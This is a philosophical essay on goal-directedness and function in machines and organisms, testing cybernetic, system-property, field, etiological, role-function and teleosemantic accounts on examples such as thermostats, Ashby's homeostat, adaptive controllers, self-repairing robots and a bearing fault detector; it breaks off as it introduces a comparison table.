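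If an end is only a final condition, it is easy to find one in almost anything. A clock reaches a final condition when its spring runs down and its hands stop. The natural reason to deny that this is the clock's goal is that nobody wants a stopped clock, but that reason depends on what people want. Taylor suspected that anyone who identifies the goal of a lifeless thing also relies on people's wishes without noticing.

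He also raised the problem of goals that do not exist. A person can search a drawer for matches that are not there. The search has a purpose, but it cannot end in a correlation with the matches, and no signal from them can guide it. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, gives the example of a salmon swimming to a home stream that has dried up, and concludes that feedback alone cannot define goal-directedness.

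One possible way round this problem is to treat the goal as a state that something in the machine specifies, whether or not that state ever comes about. Suppose a thermostat is set to 30 degrees in a house that the heater can warm only to 22. The room never reaches 30, but the setting exists and keeps the heater on. The Remote Agent's repeated commands to the camera had a goal of this kind. But the setting is part of the machine's internal organisation, which the 1943 method leaves out. An outside observer would see only a heater running at full power all winter, as it would with no thermostat.

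Rosenblueth and Wiener replied in the same issue of *Philosophy of Science* (1950). They held that if scientists are to use the concept of purpose at all, they must be able to recognise it from the act, without studying or speculating about the nature of whatever performs it. *The Engineering of Purpose* quotes their example of a car following a man along a road to run him down. Rosenblueth and Wiener asked what important difference it would make to the analysis if sensors and automatic controls steered the car instead of a human driver.

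For Taylor, the difference was that the driver wants something. In a rejoinder he admitted that he had not given his own definition of purpose, and he offered one. He called behaviour purposeful if the thing behaving desires some future state of affairs and believes that the behaviour will help bring it about. The belief need not be conscious. On his account, a man whose chair collapses under him believed that it would hold him, even if he had never thought about the chair. Taylor traced this analysis to Ducasse's 1925 paper *Explanation, Mechanism, and Teleology*. He added that the cybernetic thesis was not new, since Perry's *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation* had reviewed a nearly identical one in 1917, with the thermostat and the steam-engine governor among the examples.

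Taylor's definition easily accounts for the missing matches, because people can want things that are not there. It also excludes the thermostat, since it requires mental states that few people would attribute to one. This requirement is a serious drawback for anyone who thinks, as many biologists did, that a tadpole's development into a frog is directed to an end even though the tadpole has no desire to become a frog.

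The car example is also weaker than it looks, because it covers a single chase along a single road, and two systems that behave alike in one episode can differ greatly in what they would do in others. If the man went indoors, a human driver might park and wait for him, while an automatic car that had lost its signal might stop. Decades later, Falk (1981) still defended the feedback account in *Purpose, Feedback, and Evolution*, arguing against Taylor that negative feedback does explain what purposiveness is, and that evolution explains naturally occurring feedback systems but is not itself a feedback system.

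### Persistence, plasticity and independence

The American philosopher Ernest Nagel defined goal-directedness by what a system can do across a range of circumstances. He developed this account in a 1961 book and in lectures in 1977, drawing on earlier work by Gerd Sommerhoff and R. B. Braithwaite. Braithwaite had emphasised the variety of conditions under which a system can reach the same end. Nagel called his position the *system-property view* because it treats goal-directedness as a property a system has through the organisation of its parts, whether it is a person, a plant or an engine.

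Two of Nagel's requirements for goal-directedness are *plasticity* and *persistence*. A plastic system can reach the same end by different paths or from different starting points. A persistent system adjusts when something threatens to keep it from that end. Nagel's standard example is the water content of human blood, which stays near 90 per cent. If someone drinks a lot of water, the kidneys remove more of it from the blood. If someone sweats, the kidneys remove less and the muscles release water into the blood.

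A marble in a bowl is also plastic and persistent. It rolls to the bottom from any point on the side, and rolls back after a push. Nagel did not want to count it as goal-directed, so he took a third requirement from Sommerhoff, which he called *orthogonality*. The variables that govern the system must be independent, which means that, within limits, the value of one at a given moment is compatible with any value of the others.

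For example, the laws of physics allow a hunter's gun to point in any direction, wherever the duck is. If the gun keeps pointing at the duck, something must be matching its direction to the duck's position. No such matching is needed for the marble, because once it is three centimetres up the left side of the bowl, its position and the bowl's shape already determine how strongly gravity pulls it back.

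Nagel also applied the test to the governor that James Watt used on steam engines. Two weighted arms spin with the engine, swing outwards as it speeds up, and partly close the steam valve. The connection between the engine's speed and the spread of the arms depends on how the engine is put together, not on a law of nature. If someone unhitches the governor, any speed is compatible with any spread.

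Nagel thought it an open question whether the current line between goal-directed systems and others always has an objective basis. Suppes (2012), in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures Teleology Revisited*, quotes a relevant passage from Nagel's 1961 book. It describes how physicists before Newton regarded falling bodies and rising smoke as directed to their natural places, a classification that later physicists dropped.

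### A marble in a bowl and a heated room

The independence requirement is hard to state in a way that excludes the marble without excluding too much else. Bedau tries six versions of it in *Goal-directed systems and the good*. The simplest requires at least two independent variables. This excludes an ideal pendulum, but it admits a pendulum hung from a rubber band whose length changes with the temperature, even though the rubber band adds no goal.

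Requiring two independent *restoring* forces, as the kidneys and muscles provide, does not exclude a steel pendulum swinging above a magnet, which has gravity and magnetism. Requiring the restoring forces to be coordinated with each other as well would exclude the pendulum, but it would also exclude the regulation of water in the blood, since the kidneys and muscles each respond to the blood and not to each other. Requiring the restoring forces to be independent of the disturbing forces would exclude nearly every working regulator, because a regulator's job is to make the restoring forces depend on the disturbing ones.

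Nagel replied to this last difficulty with his point about Watt's governor, that the two may depend on each other if the system's own construction causes the dependence. Bedau answers that the marble's return also depends on construction, since gravity no longer brings the marble back if someone slices off the sides of the bowl. A final version requires the causal link between disturbance and correction to be indirect. Bedau imagines pendulums hanging from one another, with an electromagnet powered by a distant waterfall and a rubber band whose temperature depends on the traffic on the Golden Gate Bridge. The links in this system are very indirect, but it still has no goal.

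A room with a heater allows a more exact comparison, because the difference regulation makes can be calculated. Suppose that the room loses 100 watts for every degree by which it is warmer than the air outside. Its temperature T is steady when the heater's power P equals the heat loss:

P = 100 (T − Tₒ),

where Tₒ is the outside temperature. If it is 10 degrees outside, a heater running constantly at 1,000 watts keeps the room at 20. Rearranging gives T = Tₒ + P/100. Since P does not change, the room cools by as much as the air outside does. When the outside temperature falls by 5 degrees, to 5, the room falls by 5 degrees, to 15.

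Now add a proportional controller, which changes the heater's power in proportion to the error instead of switching it on and off. It has a set point of 20 degrees and adds 900 watts for each degree by which the room is too cold:

P = 1,000 + 900 (20 − T).

Setting this equal to the heat loss gives

1,000 + 900 (20 − T) = 100 (T − Tₒ),

and therefore T = 19 + Tₒ/10. At 10 degrees outside, the room is at 20 as before. At 5 degrees outside it is at 19.5, so the same cold spell now cools it by only 0.5 degrees. The heater is producing 1,450 watts, which equals the heat loss across a difference of 14.5 degrees.

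The controller makes the disturbance ten times smaller, but it does not introduce persistence or plasticity. The room with constant heating already has both, as the marble does. If someone opens the window for ten minutes and then closes it, the room drifts back to its old temperature, and it reaches that temperature from any starting point.

The smaller error does not show that something is regulating either, because an arrangement that regulates nothing can match it. A huge tank of water at 21.1 degrees, placed against the wall, could replace the heater. If 900 watts flow into the room for each degree by which the room is colder than the tank, the heat flow is 900 (21.1 − T), which, apart from rounding, equals the controller's 1,000 + 900 (20 − T). As long as the room is colder than the tank, its temperature will match the controlled room's in any weather and recover from an open window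 just as fast. A glass of well-stirred ice water has practically no error, because it stays at 0 degrees in a warm kitchen until the ice has melted.

The two rooms do differ in how temperature affects the heating. In the room next to the tank, the temperature difference between tank and room drives the heat flow. In the controlled room, a circuit uses the thermometer's reading to set the power of a separate heater. If the wire is cut, the heater can run at any power whatever the reading, as with the unhitched governor. Reversing the circuit would make the heater work harder as the room gets warmer, but no way of installing the tank would make heat flow from the cold side to the warm one.

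Neither point quite excludes the marble, since turning the bowl upside down makes the marble roll away from the centre. A better candidate is that the controller can act to correct an error that does not exist. When it is 10 degrees outside and the thermometer reads 2 degrees too high, the room settles at 18.2 degrees instead of 20, because the circuit responds to the reading and not to the actual temperature. The tank and the bowl contain no reading that could be wrong. However, persistence, plasticity and independence do not explain what makes a reading wrong, which is a question about representation.

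Indirect loops also occur in nature. Over hundreds of thousands of years, a warmer climate speeds up the chemical weathering of rock, which removes carbon dioxide from the air and cools the climate again. The rock affects how much of the sun's heat the planet retains, but supplies no heat itself. Anyone who attributes a goal to the thermostat because of its loop must either attribute one to this cycle too or find some further difference between them.

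For Bedau, the further difference is value. A marble in a bowl has no goal because nothing benefits when it returns to the bottom. If an animal kept its balance using an organ built like a marble in a bowl, the marble's movements would be part of a goal-directed system, although the physics would be the same. Something can be good for a plant because a plant has interests of its own, whether or not anyone cares about it. Water sustains the whirlpool in a draining bath but is not good for it.

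On this view, the heated room gets its goal from the householder, and the governor from the people who use the engine. A self-repairing machine would have a goal of its own only if it could be better or worse off. The view does not easily account for regulation that is no longer useful. A thermostat in an abandoned house still keeps the rooms at 20 degrees, correcting errors exactly as it did before, though nobody benefits. Bedau could reply that thermostats are still *for* keeping people warm, but that reply appeals to what the device is supposed to do rather than to any good it still does.

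### Guidance from a surrounding field

Babcock and McShea (2023), in *Goal Directedness and the Field Concept*, count the marble as goal-directed to a minimal degree rather than look for a condition that excludes it. Elsewhere they say the same of a rock falling down a well. According to their *field theory*, persistence and plasticity arise when a thing moves inside a larger physical structure, called a field, that can direct it wherever it strays.

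In *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology*, McShea and Babcock (2024) use the homing torpedo as one example and explain its steering by the sound that spreads out from the ship. The torpedo is plastic because the sound reaches it wherever it starts, and persistent because the sound is still there after a wave knocks it off course. Dung beetles use light from the night sky to keep to a straight line as they roll their food away from the pile. The beetles lost their way when experimenters fitted them with shields that blocked their view upwards.

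A field in this sense is a physical structure that contains the thing it directs and whose influence is spread out rather than confined to one spot. It need not be a field that physicists would recognise. The sloping bank of a lake is a field for the rain that runs down it, and a population of Arctic mosquitoes is a field for a herd of caribou, which moves to where the insects are less dense. The parts inside a beetle or a torpedo are necessary, but Babcock and McShea maintain that only the field directs it.

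Nagel had rejected such a broad definition because, if nearly every process is goal-directed, the term no longer distinguishes anything. Babcock and McShea reply that goal-directedness comes in degrees and that the marble has very little of it because it is so simple. But Bedau's chain of pendulums is not simple, so if complexity raises the degree, the chain should be much more goal-directed than the marble.

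The flatworm is the example closest to self-repair. If experimenters cut off a flatworm's head and tail and alter the electrical state of what remains, the worm can grow a head at each end. If they then cut off both heads, it grows two again, even though its genes have not changed. Babcock and McShea take this to show that an electrical pattern spread across the body guides the repair. The pattern is inside the worm but outside the cells it directs, since it is larger than they are and surrounds them.

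It is less clear what would play this part in a self-repairing machine. The walking robots do get some guidance from their surroundings. The four-legged robot from Cornell used tilt sensors, which respond to gravity, to identify its damaged leg, and the six-legged robot of Cully and colleagues used a camera pointed at its surroundings to estimate its speed. Without such information, a robot would be lost, as a beetle is under a shield.

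However, gravity does not favour walking. With a different program, the same sensors in the same gravitational field could bring the robot to lie flat and stay there. The program that makes it travel forward is stored in a memory chip that is smaller than any of the legs and does not surround them. A similar difficulty arises with sea turtles, which return to the beach where they hatched by tracking the Earth's magnetic field. Turtles from different beaches swim through the same field to different places, so something in the turtles must account for the difference.

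Babcock and McShea argue against guidance from within. A beetle with a stored sequence of footsteps would go wrong at the first bump, and one with a stored map would go wrong if the map did not match the ground. This argument applies to a machine that carries out stored instructions blindly, but not to one that stores only the state to be reached and measures how far away it is. Such a machine gets its present position from its surroundings and its destination from memory. If Babcock and McShea also called the stored state a field, a field would no longer have to surround what it directs, and they would lose the feature that explained persistence and plasticity.

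### Four machines tested

Roman concrete has a modest plasticity and persistence, because it seals many different cracks and would start again if a seal broke while there was still lime nearby. The sealing slows as a crack narrows, because less water gets in. On the 1943 account, the concrete still lacks a goal in the strict, teleological sense, since nothing in it responds to a measured difference between a cracked state and a whole one.

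Nagel's independence test doesn't clearly settle whether the concrete is goal-directed. Chemical law links water to new crystals, much as physical law links the marble's position to the pull that brings it back. But the link depends on the lumps of lime, which are part of the construction. Under field theory, the concrete would be minimally goal-directed, with the water-filled crack guiding the dissolved calcium much as the lake bank guides the rain. Bedau's account has the odd result that the sealing could be part of a goal-directed system even if the builders never intended it, as long as it benefits the people who use the building.

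The voter performs better than the concrete, but the case for saying it has a goal is weaker. Its output stays correct whichever one of the three computers fails, and the computers' values are independent in Nagel's sense, since any value from one is compatible with any value from another. But nothing in the system changes to compensate for the failure. The voter passes on 4 degrees both before and after the fault, and the two healthy computers keep doing what they were already doing.

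The voter also receives no signal from the goal. It compares the three values with one another, never with the position of the rudder or the course of the aircraft. If two computers agree on 31 degrees, it passes on 31 degrees, and no later event makes it revise the choice. An autopilot that contains the voter may well be goal-directed on the cybernetic account, because it compares the aircraft's heading with a reference, but that does not mean each of its parts has a goal. Field theory also gives little reason to call the voter goal-directed, since no larger structure brings it back to a path.

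The homeostat does not fit the 1943 classification of active behaviour as either random or purposeful, because its individual steps are random but the process as a whole is directed. Its switches step through settings taken from a table of random numbers, and neither the size nor the direction of a magnet's deviation affects which setting comes next. But the stepping ends only when the magnets are back within their limit.

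The homeostat fits Nagel's criteria for goal-directedness very well. It recovered when Ashby reversed a connection and when he joined two magnets with a glass fibre, and no law of nature linked those disturbances to the settings that corrected for them. Its goal is harder to identify. Okasha regards this as a basic weakness of such accounts, because a system's actual behaviour usually fits several possible goals. The homeostat's goal could be to return its magnets to the centre, to keep them within 45 degrees, or to stop the stepping, since all three happen together.

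Experiments can sometimes show which condition a system responds to. Okasha discusses plankton that move up and down in the water during the day, which keeps the light around them roughly constant and may also help them avoid predators. An experimenter can use artificial light to show that the plankton are responding to the light. Similarly, if the homeostat's relay contacts were moved from 45 degrees to 60, a magnet at 50 degrees would no longer trip the switches. This would show that the switches respond to the limit and not to the centre.

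The same reasoning applies to the response that Ashby trained into the machine by punishing it. If a later disturbance had set off the switches, they would have stopped at any stable setting, whether or not it produced the trained response. Only Ashby could have restored that response, by punishing the machine again. The trained pattern was therefore a goal of Ashby and the homeostat together, while the homeostat alone persisted only in keeping its magnets within the limit. The random table is awkward for field theory. The currents from the other units surround each magnet and push it about, but nothing larger than the switch guides the switch to a stable setting.

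The adaptive controller comes closest to satisfying all the cybernetic requirements. Its error is the difference between the motor's speed and the output of a reference model, so it has the "correlation" with another event that the original definition requires. It also illustrates what Nagel meant by independence, because the motor's strength k and the controller's amplification θ can take any combination of values. Only the adjustment rule matches them, by raising θ after damage until the speed returns to 2.

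If someone reconnects the motor backwards, the same rule drives it faster and faster in the wrong direction. Judged by its behaviour alone, the machine no longer has a speed of 2 as its goal, because it moves away from that speed wherever it starts and pushes harder if someone slows it down. Bedau argues more generally that if persistence and plasticity were enough for goal-directedness, a malfunctioning system would count as directed to whatever wrong state it now tends towards. An engineer would say that the controller is still supposed to hold the speed at 2 and is failing. The engineer could cite the reference model, which still specifies 2, but the reversed connection is also part of the machine, and the behaviour results from both. To call one the standard and the other the fault, the engineer has to know what the controller is for.

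## Where a machine's functions come from

Calling the reversed controller faulty relies on a claim about its function. Accounts of function are easier to compare on a simpler machine, such as a spacecraft module that restarts an electronics unit whenever the unit stops responding. The module's function is to restart the unit, so if the unit freezes and the module does nothing, the module has failed. Its heat also warms the circuit board next to it, but that is only a side effect.

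Philosophers call such functions "normative". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) explains that they usually mean only that a part can have the function of doing something it does not or even cannot do, which implies nothing about what anyone ought to do. For example, a pineal gland too damaged to release melatonin still has the function of releasing it.

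Tugby (2024), in *Teleology*, compares a badly diseased heart with a wooden spoon. Neither can pump blood, but only the heart is defective. Similarly, neither a broken repair module nor the bracket that holds it can restart anything, and a theory of function has to explain why only the module is defective.

A repair module is idle most of the time, so it can be broken for years before anyone notices. Toyoshima and Jansen's *Malfunctioning Artifacts* (2025) distinguishes having a malfunction from malfunctioning. A parked car with a fuel-soaked ignition plug *has a malfunction* because it would not start if someone tried. It *is malfunctioning* only when someone tries and it does not start. Similarly, a repair module with a severed wire has a malfunction from the moment the wire breaks, but is malfunctioning only once a unit freezes.

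The severed wire also shows why a function cannot simply be an ability. The module can no longer restart the unit. If that ability were its function, the module would have lost its function too, and so could not be failing to perform it.

### Being there because of an effect

In 1973 the American philosopher Larry Wright proposed a formula that, according to Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, decisively reoriented the debate. Wright held that the function of X is Z if two conditions are met:

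- X is there because it does Z.
- Z is a consequence of X's being there.

The module's function is to restart frozen units, because engineers installed it for that reason and the restarts result from its presence. The heat it gives off also results from its presence, but that is not why engineers installed it. The same formula applies to kidneys, with natural selection in place of the engineers.

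The philosopher Christopher Boorse replied with a counterexample in *Wright on functions* (1976). A scientist builds a laser that draws chlorine gas through a rubber hose, and the hose springs a leak. The scientist notices the leak, but the gas knocks him out before he can mend it. He would have mended the leak if it hadn't released gas, so the leak is still there because it releases gas. The release of gas is also a consequence of the leak. By Wright's formula, the leak therefore has the function of releasing gas, even though the leak is only a defect.

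A self-repairing machine could easily produce such cases. For example, a short circuit in the repair module might silence the alarm that would have reported it. The machine repairs every fault it detects, so this one remains because it silences the alarm. Under Wright's formula, silencing the alarm is therefore the short circuit's function.

The formula also has trouble with a module that left the factory with a broken chip. The module's function is still to restart units, but it has never restarted one, so restarting units cannot explain why it is there.

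### Roles in a larger system

*Functional analysis* (Cummins, 1975) shifted attention from why a part is there to what it contributes to some capacity of the system that contains it. Philosophers call such contributions *role functions*. An engineer can explain the spacecraft's capacity to stay in service by breaking it down into simpler capacities, such as detecting a silent unit, cutting its power and switching it back on. The module's role is to do these things, and the engineer can identify that role without knowing who built the module or why.

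A part's role depends on the capacity under study. For an engineer who wants to explain how the circuit boards stay warm, the module is a heater. Cummins accepted that functions depend on what the investigator wants to explain. This can give odd results. The heart's activity helps make the circulatory system noisy, for example, so making noise can count as one of the heart's functions. Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, adds that clouds have the role of making rain in the water cycle but have no purpose.

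Role functions also lack a standard of failure. As Millikan points out, Cummins required anything that functions as a pump to be capable of pumping. On this account, a module with a severed wire cannot restart a unit, so it does not have that role and has not failed at it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some defenders of role functions accept this result and deny that biology needs an objective notion of malfunction. Others define malfunction as a departure from what is typical.

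On Boorse's statistical approach, a heart that does not beat is defective because hearts typically beat. Tugby discusses the objection that a pandemic could stop most hearts without making the stopped ones healthy. Boorse answers by comparing them with hearts over a longer period, though it is unclear how far back to go. The problem is worse for machines. If a factory's first ten thousand repair modules all contain the same bug, the typical module does nothing, but all are defective. A one-off spacecraft has no class of similar machines to compare it with.

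### Copies and their ancestors

Millikan defines function by history instead, in a version of the *selected-effects account*. In rough outline, a thing can acquire a *proper function* in two ways:

- **Directly.** It is a copy of earlier things that did F, and it exists partly because they did F.
- **By derivation.** It comes from a device whose own function is to do F, and which normally does F by producing things of this sort.

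A diseased heart has the direct function of pumping, however badly it works, because ancestral hearts pumped, which helped to spread the genes that built it. The leak in Boorse's hose has no such function, because it is not a copy of earlier leaks that spread by releasing gas. The short circuit that silences its own alarm lacks one for the same reason.

If a company keeps making copies of a repair module because earlier ones restarted units, restarting units is a direct function of every copy, even one with a broken chip. A prototype isn't copied from earlier modules, but it can have a derived function. Millikan argues that intentions have proper functions that match their contents. So an engineer's intention to build something that restarts units has the function of bringing about restarts, and the prototype derives its function from that intention.

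The products of the repair process also have derived functions. When Cully and colleagues' six-legged robot loses a leg, its search algorithm produces a gait that perhaps no robot has used before. The new gait has the derived function of moving the robot quickly despite the damage. If the camera mismeasures the robot's speed, the search may settle on a gait that makes the robot stumble. That gait still has the function but cannot perform it. Millikan considers such cases important because the devices that confer derived functions sometimes work under abnormal conditions.

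Functions can lapse as circumstances change. Penguins' flippers evolved from wings but no longer have the function of flight, so some philosophers hold that only recent selection determines a trait's function. By the same reasoning, a restart routine would lose its function if programmers kept copying it out of habit into spacecraft that no longer carried the unit it was written to restart.

A part can also become useful in a way that played no role in its history. Sea turtles dig nests with their flippers, and Boorse regards digging as a function of the flippers whether or not they evolved for it. Suppose the operators find that the module's heat keeps a nearby valve from freezing, and start to rely on it. They then have a use for the heat, but it has no selected function until someone makes copies of the module because of it.

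### What designers specify and users want

Toyoshima and Jansen describe a common distinction between *design functions*, which come from the designer, and *use functions*, which come from what people use a thing for, as when someone opens a paint can with a screwdriver. Restarting units is the module's design function, and warming the valve is a use function.

They also quote the philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker's definition of malfunction. An artefact malfunctions if it fails to perform its intended function when a competent operator tries to use it under the conditions for which it was designed. The function must also be physically possible, so an amulet does not malfunction when it fails to drive away evil spirits. The mention of an operator fits self-repair awkwardly, because a repair module is meant to work without anyone's help, and when a unit freezes in deep space, nobody may be trying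 to use the module. The definition still applies if the people who launched the spacecraft count as using the module for as long as it is switched on.

A designer's specification can set a very exact standard, but Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2014) argue in *On malfunctioning software* that software cannot fall short of it in the way other artefacts can. A well-designed screwdriver may fail because its tip has worn away. A program's instructions do not wear away, so if it does the wrong thing on working hardware, they say, the fault lies in its design. On this view, the Remote Agent's deadlock was a design error by its programmers.

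de Haas and Houkes (2025), in *Can't Software Malfunction?*, reply that this argument assumes that engineers completely control a machine through a self-contained program. Modern software is too complex for any technique to find every fault reliably, and running it involves the activities of many other people and systems. Its performance can therefore get worse without a hardware failure or a design error. This seems right for a repair routine that stops working because someone has updated another program on which it depends. The routine's instructions are the same as before, but it no longer does what it is for.

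### Repair routines that training produced

Trained neural networks raise a different problem, because nobody specified what their inner parts should do. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes them as grown rather than built. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) points out that even designers with full access to the training process may not understand how a network learns.

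The 68-kilogram robot's network learned to keep it walking after a joint loses power. A group of units inside the network might shift the robot's weight off the disabled leg. Nobody would have designed this routine, and perhaps nobody has found it.

Hurshman (2024) argues that the parts of opaque networks have no functions that derive from intentions, because engineers lack the necessary beliefs about how the parts work. On this view, the engineers intended the robot to walk but had no intention about these units that could give the units a function. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a 2026 conference paper, reports this argument and tries to answer it.

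According to the conference paper, people's intentions for a whole system can indirectly give functions to its parts. A system has a *deployment function* to do G if people design, deploy or use it to do G. A component has the function of doing F if it contributes to G by doing F. For example, the Romans wanted concrete that would last in seawater, and theirs did because some of its minerals form plate-like structures that resist fracture. They knew nothing of these structures, but the paper holds that the minerals still had the function of forming them. Likewise, the units have the function of shifting the robot's weight if doing so helps the robot walk and people use the robot for walking.

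Defenders of the selected-effects theory can reach the same conclusion by a different argument. The units may have their present settings because similar settings shifted the weight successfully during training and so earned reward. If so, their function comes from that training history, whatever the engineers believed.

The two accounts can give different results when a robot's use differs from its training. If training never included a dead joint but the finished network happens to recover from one, the recovery is not a selected effect, because it did not shape the network. It still has a deployment function if people use the robot where joints often fail, because it contributes to what they use the robot for. Alternatively, training may have rewarded a quick return to walking, but the owner uses the robot to carry glassware, which breaks when the robot lurches along on three legs. The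 recovery routine is then working properly according to its training history, but it does not contribute to the robot's job.

The conference paper favours deployment because researchers who study the insides of networks usually want to know how a component helps or harms the network's current performance. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes this work as forming hypotheses about a component's functional role, based on what activates the component and what happens afterwards. Researchers can do this without a record of the training. But someone who wants to know why the routine exists needs the training history, so the choice between the accounts depends partly on the question being asked.

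Damage is a harder problem for deployment functions. If a component has a function only because it contributes something, a damaged component that contributes nothing seems to have no function that it is failing to perform. The paper avoids this by calling a component faulty when it fails to make its *characteristic* contribution. "Characteristic" must then refer to something beyond the component's present state, such as what it did before the damage or what its counterparts do in undamaged copies of the network. Engineers can easily check this if they have kept a copy, but the comparison doesn't help with units that were useless from the start in every copy.

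### The argument that purposes stay with the maker

If a machine's functions come from its designers, owners or trainers, it may seem that its purposes are all theirs. The argument can be set out as follows:

1. A designed machine has its functions because its makers intended it to have certain effects.
2. If a function comes from someone's intention, the purpose it serves is that person's and not the machine's.
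3. A designed machine has no other source of purposes.
4. Therefore, a designed machine has only its makers' purposes.

The premise that functions come from makers' intentions is plausible for the restart module but doubtful for the trained robot, whose weight-shifting routine may get its function from training or from how a later owner uses it. The conclusion would at least have to include users as well as makers.

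The premise about intentions relies on where a purpose came from to determine whose it is, but these are different questions. Tugby notes that a homing missile's goal-directedness typically depends on a programmer, but on the cybernetic analysis it is still largely a feature of the missile. Similarly, parents may have a child so that someone will take over the farm, but that does not make running the farm the child's purpose. Because the child has desires and the missile does not, the comparison does not show that the missile has purposes of its own, only that being made for a purpose does not rule them out.

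An organism altered by engineers is a better test of whether a designed thing can have purposes from another source. Engineers have modified bacteria to produce human insulin, which serves people and does nothing for the bacteria, so this function fits the argument well. But the bacteria also repair their own DNA, and their repair enzymes have that function because of natural selection, not the engineers.

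Suppose the engineers invent every gene in the bacterium from scratch, including one for a new repair enzyme. At first the enzyme has only a derived function, which comes from the engineers' intentions. After thousands of generations in which bacteria with a working enzyme outlive those without one, it also has a selected function, whatever the engineers now want. A designed thing can therefore acquire functions that do not depend on its makers' intentions. Most machines cannot acquire functions this way because they do not reproduce, not because they are designed.

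A function borrowed from people's intentions is as good a standard of failure as an organ's function. A can opener that cannot open cans is as defective as a heart that cannot pump, and its function may be specified more precisely. Millikan applies the same definition of function to both, though the history behind the can opener's function is longer because it includes those intentions.

Borrowed functions are also weaker because an owner can change them just by deciding to. The owner of a broken thermostat can make it a paperweight by deciding to use it as one, but nobody can change the function of a heart that way. Borrowed functions also can't explain how minds came to have intentions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that such an explanation would be circular if the functions it relied on already depended on intentions.

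### A self-repairing machine that nobody made

Millikan imagines scattered molecules coming together by chance to form an exact double of a person. Because the double has no history, its heart does not have the function of pumping blood, and scratching an itch has no function for it either.

The same accident could produce a double of the six-legged robot. If the double lost a leg, it would search for a new gait and walk again, just like the original. On Millikan's account, its search algorithm has no proper function, so the new gait cannot derive one from it. On Cummins's account, its parts have the same role functions as the original's. If someone finds the double and puts it to work, it acquires use functions and deployment functions at once.

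Under Wright's formula, the double's parts have no functions at first, since none of them is there because of anything it does. But suppose the double also has a repair module, which one day restarts the cooling system and saves the whole machine, including the module, from burning out. From then on, the module is there because it restarts things, so restarting things is its function. Philosophers who ground functions in self-maintenance develop a similar idea, with stricter conditions.

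Millikan argues that the double's parts would only seem to have functions, as fool's gold seems to be gold, although many people feel that the functions must be real. She intends her definition to identify what functions actually are, as chemists identified water with H₂O, and imaginary cases do not refute definitions of that kind. She treats feedback and goal-directed behaviour as signs of purpose rather than what purpose consists in, much as litmus paper turning red is a sign of acidity. She adds that nothing in the actual world shows complicated signs of this kind without having the right sort of history.

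A network that recovered from a type of damage absent from its training would challenge that last claim, because the recovery would look purposeful without having been selected for. Millikan could answer that the recovery gets its function from the designers' general intention to build a robot that keeps walking. That answer would bring her account close to one based on deployment functions.

Her denial is easier to accept if the example changes slightly. Suppose the accident produces the robot with one wire missing, so that it cannot search for a new gait. This robot seems broken only because it resembles robots that people built to adapt. Without that comparison, it is just an object that does some things and not others, and it has not failed to do anything.

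The double, which has no maker, is also a problem for the argument that a machine's purposes belong to its maker, not to the machine. If the double has purposes of its own, then the physically identical original lacks them only because somebody built it, and being made by accident would be an advantage. History can't explain this difference, since on Millikan's account the double has fewer functions than the original. If the double has no purposes of its own, then the original must lack them because of something missing from both machines, not because it has a maker. Design by itself is therefore a poor reason to deny that a machine has its own purposes.

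### Functions that depend on goals

In the example of the reversed controller, the engineer used the controller's function to decide what its goal was. Tugby argues for the opposite order, in which functions depend on goals. In Boorse's version of this view, a part X performs the function Z at a given time if, by doing Z at that time, X contributes to a goal of some goal-directed system. By this definition, causing tides is not a function of the moon, because the moon does not contribute to any system's goal by causing them.

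A part can *perform* a function without *having* it. A pocketbook that stops a bullet performs the function of protecting a soldier, but that is not what pocketbooks are for. Likewise, if the module's heat frees a frozen valve once, by luck, the module performs a function it does not have. According to Boorse, a part has a function if it makes such contributions regularly.

A coat peg has no goal, but it has a function because it contributes to the goals of people who hang up their coats. The repair module might similarly get its function from the operators' goal of collecting data, from a goal of the spacecraft if the spacecraft is goal-directed, or from both, since one part can serve several systems. For example, eating insects helps a bird survive and may also help keep the insect population in balance.

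If functions depend on goals, the engineer cannot use the controller's function to establish its goal without arguing in a circle. One way out is to say that the goal is the engineer's own, but then the controller's function is again borrowed from the engineer. Tugby instead grounds many cases of goal-directedness in *powers*, which are real properties of a system that are directed at outcomes whether or not those outcomes occur. Tugby also denies that anything non-teleological fully explains this directedness. This account allows for goals that a system never reaches. But reversing the motor's connection also changes the controller's powers, giving it a power to run away from the reference speed. The account still needs something to determine which of the controller's powers fixes its goal.

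Even a clear answer about where a machine's functions come from would leave open whether the machine is an agent. A heart has a function on every account described here. It can fail at that function, and it even compensates for some changes, for example by pumping harder when more blood flows into it. But when someone runs for a bus, the agent is the runner rather than the heart.

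## What a fault detector represents and how it can be wrong

A state can be mistaken only if it represents something as being the case. A heart can fail without being mistaken, but a thermometer that reads 2 degrees too high seems to be mistaken as well as faulty, and so does an alarm that goes off when nothing is broken. Whether the alarm really is mistaken depends on what it means.

According to *teleosemantics*, what a state represents depends on what the mechanisms that produce and use it are supposed to do. This allows a fault detector's alarm to be false. If an alarm meant whatever caused it, it could never be false, because anything that set it off would be part of its meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who mistakes a small fox for a cat. If beliefs meant whatever caused them, that person's belief would mean "a cat or a small fox" and would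 be true.

### Four alarms about one bearing

Suppose a pump's shaft turns on a main bearing, and the pump has a spare bearing. A thermometer measures the main bearing's temperature, and a model predicts what that temperature should be from the pump's speed. If the reading is more than 15 degrees above the prediction, the detector sends an alarm to a repair module, which moves the shaft onto the spare. Engineers built the pump this way because a worn bearing rubs, heats up and eventually seizes.

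For Millikan, a representation is a signal from a *producer* to a *consumer* that selection or learning has shaped to cooperate with each other. When a beaver senses danger, it slaps the water with its tail, and other beavers dive. Diving benefits them only if there is danger, so the splash means danger at that place and time. In the pump, the detector is the producer, the alarm is the signal and the repair module is the consumer. The engineers made the detector and the module cooperate.

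In *Teleosemantics*, Papineau (2016) proposes that a signal represents the condition that ensures that the response of its consumer, the system that uses the signal, achieves that consumer's purpose. The repair module responds to the alarm by moving the shaft, and its purpose is to prevent a seizure. Moving the shaft prevents a seizure only if the main bearing is worn, so the alarm means "bearing worn".

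Whether an alarm is false depends on which meaning we give it. If the model predicts 50 degrees, a reading above 65 sets off the alarm. The table compares three possible meanings in four situations.

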